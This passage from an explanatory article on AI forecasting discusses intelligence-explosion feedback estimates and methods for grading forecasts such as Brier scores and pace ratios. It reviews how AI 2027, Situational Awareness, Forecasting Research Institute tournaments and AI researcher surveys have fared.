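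She notes that this matches the employees' estimate of 12, but the agreement adds little support, given how weak METR considers those estimates. Tadepalli's objection also applies here. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in software, Cotra's formula requires 6.25 times the labour if computing for experiments grows no faster than before, but only 2.5 times if it rises by the same factor.

Cotra then considers what happens if faster progress keeps accelerating further progress. Rodriguez gives an example in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the two steps after that take three months and six weeks. That makes eight years of progress in under two years, and if the pattern continued, the total time would never exceed 24 months. This curve is a steeper version of the one titotal criticised. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but says it points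 to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, have projected.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is considerably more likely.

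Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback is far too weak for an intelligence explosion. By his estimate, it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. In a simplified model, one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement r times as large, which produces a third r times as large again, and so on. If r is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement. Naam's estimate corresponds to r between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

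Naam's main reason is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the same pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, but the two disagree about whether AI's contribution to research is growing faster than the research is getting harder.

Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's assessment. He used evidence from OpenAI to argue that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A near-doubling at Anthropic makes that harder to argue, at least for that company, but one faster year doesn't show that r exceeds 1. A single increase in researchers' productivity could produce the same result and then level off. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index for the whole field.

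## How can a published forecast be judged, and how have past ones done?

Cotra and Naam look at much the same trends and expect very different futures, and it will take time to find out who is right. Many older forecasts have already come true or failed. Grading one takes five steps:

1. Recover the exact claim, including its date and any conditions.
2. Settle which measure decides the outcome and who applies it.
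3. Work out what a simple baseline would have predicted, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes".
4. Score the forecast and the baseline in the same way.
5. Check whether the measure itself has changed since the forecast.

### Recovering the claim

Anyone grading *AI 2027* has to decide whether to test the scenario or its authors' actual beliefs. The title suggests that they expected superhuman AI in 2027, but one of them, Eli Lifland, writes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that his median date for a superhuman coder (the date he thought it was as likely to arrive before as after) was 2030, and that the team's model gave December 2028.

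Readers can also easily miss the conditions attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert considers that condition 80% likely to be met. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

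The panel's definition of AGI is demanding too. A commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question is whether most panellists will agree that such a system exists. A question in an earlier tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Both questions will have clear answers, but the answers will depend on people's opinions as well as on what AI can do.

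A forecast of how many panelists will choose an answer is easy to misreport as the probability that the answer is true. Someone can expect a quarter of the panel to choose an answer without giving it a 25% chance of being true. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report on its panel after critics pointed out an error of this kind.

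If the original claim is vague, a grader can propose a precise version and invite the forecaster to object. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* does this for Anthropic's prediction about very powerful AI. One test on its list is whether AI could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of the things on its list by the start of July 2027.

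### Baselines and changing measures

An accurate forecast shows skill only where it differs from a baseline, such as the current trend continuing. Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The best ECI score at the time was 154, and the top score was rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast was 169, about what that trend would give. If the score comes out at 169, she will have been right, but so will anyone who extended the trend.

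Cotra's forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. That falls between the results of a seven-month doubling time, which gives about 16 hours after a year, and a four-month doubling time, which gives about 39. But METR's task suite at the time couldn't reliably measure a horizon that long. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks, which would change what the number means.

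A similar change affected OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates ordinary computer programs. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, had to compare a prediction about the original test with results on a corrected version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the original and 31% on the corrected version. The reviewer considered the two versions comparable because skilled people score about 70% on both. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 62% on the corrected version, and its lead over Operator is 24 points using Operator's original score or 31 using its corrected one.

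### Scoring a probability

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast against what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
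|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance only slightly more than one who gave it 10%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 1% forecast twice as much, which makes it better suited to rare events that matter a great deal. However, it gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast for something that happens, and no number of good forecasts can offset that.

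Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, she can expect 0.30, and if she says 50%, she gets 0.25.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a place where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says "60%" on five of those ten days, including all three rainy ones, and "0%" on the other five is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.12.

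Judging calibration takes many forecasts. Cotra listed five tasks, gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each one by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. If 80% is correct and the tasks are independent, she has a 74% chance of getting at least four right. If the true chance is only 60%, she still has about a one-in-three chance of doing so.

Scores are also hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions, because some questions are easier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a correction that gives smaller penalties for errors on hard questions and less credit for success on easy ones. Brier scores can also grade AI forecasters. Lu (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that the best models of the time seemed to beat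 a human crowd but did worse than experts.

### The pace ratio

Many AI forecasts give a capability level and a date but no probability. For these, a grader can calculate a *pace ratio*, which is the observed progress divided by the progress the forecast predicted for the same period.

For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. The pace ratio is

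(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

so progress went at about a fifth of the predicted pace. But at least 16% of the problems had faulty tests, which leaves about 84% for a model that has neither luck nor leaked answers. The prediction of 85% was close to unreachable however fast AI improved at programming.

The ratio also depends on the scale and the starting point. Cotra predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue times twelve) would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion in 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion. She later heard from a friend that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and she thinks she made her forecast by multiplying the $4.5 billion figure she had been given.

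| Method | Pace ratio |
|---|---|
| Growth in dollars | 2.1 |
| Number of doublings | 1.4 |
| Number of doublings, from $6.4 billion, with the same predicted multiple | 1.2 |

Doublings make more sense as a scale because she forecast a multiple. On that scale, and with the higher starting figure, her forecast was only somewhat too low.

### Vague wording and lenient grades

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published and graded its own predictions since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The most recent batch had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

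Some of the partial hits come from vague wording. One prediction was that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but scientists disagreed on how significant they were. A better prediction would have named a journal, prize or panel of judges.

Other grades look inconsistent. The report predicted that an investigation would follow the misuse of a generative AI company's products around the 2024 American election. It graded this as partial, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." It also commented "Not yet" on a prediction from the same year about self-improving agents, but counted that one as a miss. It counted a third prediction, that small models would match the best score on an image test, as a hit, although the model in question scored 89.53% and the record was 90.88%.

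The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page acknowledges that its authors grade themselves and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. It also publishes the original wording and a reason for every grade, so outsiders can find these cases. Still, the 48% hit rate is weak evidence of skill because the predictions have no probabilities, and the same rate would be impressive for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

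Counting only the claims already settled can also make a forecaster look too accurate. If a forecaster predicts in 2025 that ten events will happen by 2030, and three have happened by 2027, all the settled claims are correct. The other seven can't fail until 2030, so the forecaster's record in 2027 is perfect even if all seven later turn out wrong.

Forecasters often revise their forecasts midway, which is sensible but complicates grading. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance for eleven months and 90% in the last month before it happens has a Brier score of 0.01 if only the final forecast is graded, but 0.59 if the score is averaged over the year. A reader who had to make plans in January needs the average.

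### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment of this kind, with 15 quantitative predictions. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 |
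| Growth in computing power | – | Mostly on pace |

The forecasters sorted the predictions into categories, such as computing power and benchmarks, and averaged the categories' pace ratios. The result was 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. When they weighted each prediction equally instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will have. This is a good reason, but the answer ranges from 58% to 84% depending on the method, so "slower than predicted" is a much safer conclusion than "65%".

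Time horizons have two pace ratios because the graph that the forecasters published in April 2025 contained an error. The 80% time horizon progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph and at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The second ratio tests the model, but someone grading the published forecast should use 0.66, since the graph is what readers saw.

Being on pace in 2025 is also a weak test of a forecast whose curve steepens later. The central run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May 2026 the longest horizon METR had reported was 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December.

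The prediction about how much AI speeds up research did worst, partly because the forecasters later revised their estimate of the starting figure. For example, forecasters might believe that AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.5 times a year later. If they then learn that the true starting figure was 1.1, and estimate 1.3 at the end of the year, they appear to have seen no progress when measured from their original figure, even though the speedup rose by the 0.2 they predicted. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The grade does understate progress in such a case, but it fairly reflects the forecasters' error about the starting point.

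The distinction confused outside reviewers. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts cited 17% for this speed-up and put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that the 17% measures the pace of change, not the level, and that the 80% averages revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, and valuation, which was behind. Outsiders who start from the forecasters' own figures are checking the reasoning more than the facts. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario directly with benchmark results, which is a more independent test.

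In August 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a single figure. They had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. Removing a low ratio raises the average even if the others stay the same. For example, the mean of five pace ratios of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.64, but it rises to 0.75 if the 0.2 is removed. The largest remaining error was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI, which didn't change in the survey the forecasters had chosen.

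They grade the story less formally, and think most of its events for 2025 happened on schedule. They had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the real lead at two months at most. They called the section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, "more of a miss".

The forecasters use the pace ratio to revise their dates. In *AI 2027*, AI automates all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the range becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The calculation assumes that the scenario, which was too fast for 2025, will be too fast by the same factor for events of a very different kind.

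Their own expectations moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. They have also clarified that their dates now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with nothing such as government intervention slowing it down. If a government does slow it down, a missed date will no longer count against them, so anyone grading the forecast will have to estimate how fast AI could have advanced otherwise.

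### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He also expected trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a US government project that would take over the leading AI companies' work by 2027 or 2028. Two years later, graders mostly agree on how his forecasts about the technology have done, but disagree on those about politics, money and open models.

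*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) finds that most of Aschenbrenner's claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60%, and he expected the next generation or two of models to master it. By May 2026 the best score was 94.3%. He also expected electricity to limit the growth of data centres more than chips would, which became a common view in the industry.

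Aschenbrenner's political claims did much worse. Congress did not provide trillions of dollars, the AI companies did not merge, and the US loosened its controls on chip exports, though he had expected it to tighten them. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about keeping AI systems under control has held up worst.

Some of these are not clear predictions. Dubach counts it in Aschenbrenner's favour that American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf, because Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. Aschenbrenner was warning that nobody should, and he gave no estimate of how likely it was. Conversely, if a government ignores a proposal, that doesn't show that a forecast was wrong.

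*How did Leo do* (2026) presents a March 2026 evaluation of Aschenbrenner's predictions by Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini criticising the results. The evaluation listed AI revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two and that it wasn't yet April, and the evaluation's author softened the wording.

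The reader had a point, because Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months. His path to $100 billion required about $71 billion in March, so a figure of $60 billion was about six weeks behind. The bigger problem is deciding whose revenue counts, because another reader put Anthropic's alone at about $20 billion.

In the same discussion, the maker of a competing scorecard counted three predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as undecided. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. Others replied that much of this progress came from *distillation*, or training a model on another model's answers, so the pace of progress still depended on the leading companies.

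The same scorecard lists the government project as open because its deadline hasn't passed, while Dubach provisionally counts it as a failure. Readers also disagreed about the race between the US and China. One saw no evidence of a race, and another thought that China's companies had become more competitive but that its government wasn't pushing hard for AGI.

An overall grade for the essay therefore depends on which claims the grader includes and how much weight each gets. The essay's record is encouraging for someone using it to plan power stations, but its case for a government project relied on political and military claims, where the record is poor or unsettled. Even the technical successes should be compared with what an informed reader could have predicted at the time. Dubach notes that someone who read chip-industry analysis and investor presentations could have worked out most of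 them.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* reflect the views of a few people. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's 2025 review, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then.

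On AI, both groups expected much slower progress. The review gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
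| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question and each group as one forecaster, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

How much better the experts did than the superforecasters depends on whether the four questions are independent. If they are, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the chance that each group assigned to all four outcomes together. The experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of the four results. In that case the results amount to one surprise, to which the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters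 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

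Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

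### The current panel

Readers can follow newer forecasts through the institute's expert panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest reported was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already more than the public's forecast for December. Measured in doublings, 89% of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks. (Naam's figure of four hours for the same model would put it above all three forecasts.)

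The median panellist went wrong by expecting growth at the pace METR had measured since 2019, a doubling every seven months, rather than at the faster recent pace of a doubling every four months. Starting from 1.5 hours, the seven-month baseline gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, almost exactly the experts' answer, while the four-month baseline gives 6.4 hours.

Over longer periods, the experts expected a marked slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028, and the public by 2037. If the two trends continued, the horizon would reach eight hours in February or September 2027. Progress could still slow, or METR's new tasks could make the old and new figures hard to compare, so these forecasts haven't been shown to be wrong yet.

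### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They estimate when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the surveys call *high-level machine intelligence*. A separate question asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the last two surveys:

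| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's date for occupations is 2116, 69 years after its date for tasks, 2047. Respondents may have thought of difficult whole jobs, such as surgeon or judge, when they read "occupation" and of small, separate pieces of work when they read "task". A journalist can cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in 2047, or that they expect it in 2116.

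The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so wording can't explain the change. The samples differed, but a more likely explanation is that researchers reacted to the rapid progress of language models between the surveys. A forecast date that can move so far so quickly is not accurate to within a decade.

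*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. The survey's organisers checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the people who responded in each group could still have had different opinions from those who didn't.

Nobody can score the main dates for decades. The respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, but if that doesn't happen, a 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Their short-term forecasts about specific tasks are more useful for grading. They gave at least even odds that AI could do each of these by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work, and download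 and fine-tune a language model by itself.

### Too slow, too fast

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. An earlier model by Cotra predicted progress that was too slow, largely because it assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the real figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close.

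Forecasts for 2025 tended to overestimate progress on benchmarks. In a survey at the end of 2024, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified a year later, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Cotra, who took part, made the same two mistakes. Earlier forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, but raising all the 2025 benchmark forecasts to correct for this would have made most of them worse.

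No group has been reliably better at forecasting AI progress. AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. Opinions also vary widely within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a very hard programming test, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

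People who expect human-level AI soonest have not been consistently right either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected it before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, in a year when most benchmark forecasts were too high. But Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of this. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

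We can't yet use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with the risks they expected humanity to face by 2100. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. It includes the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
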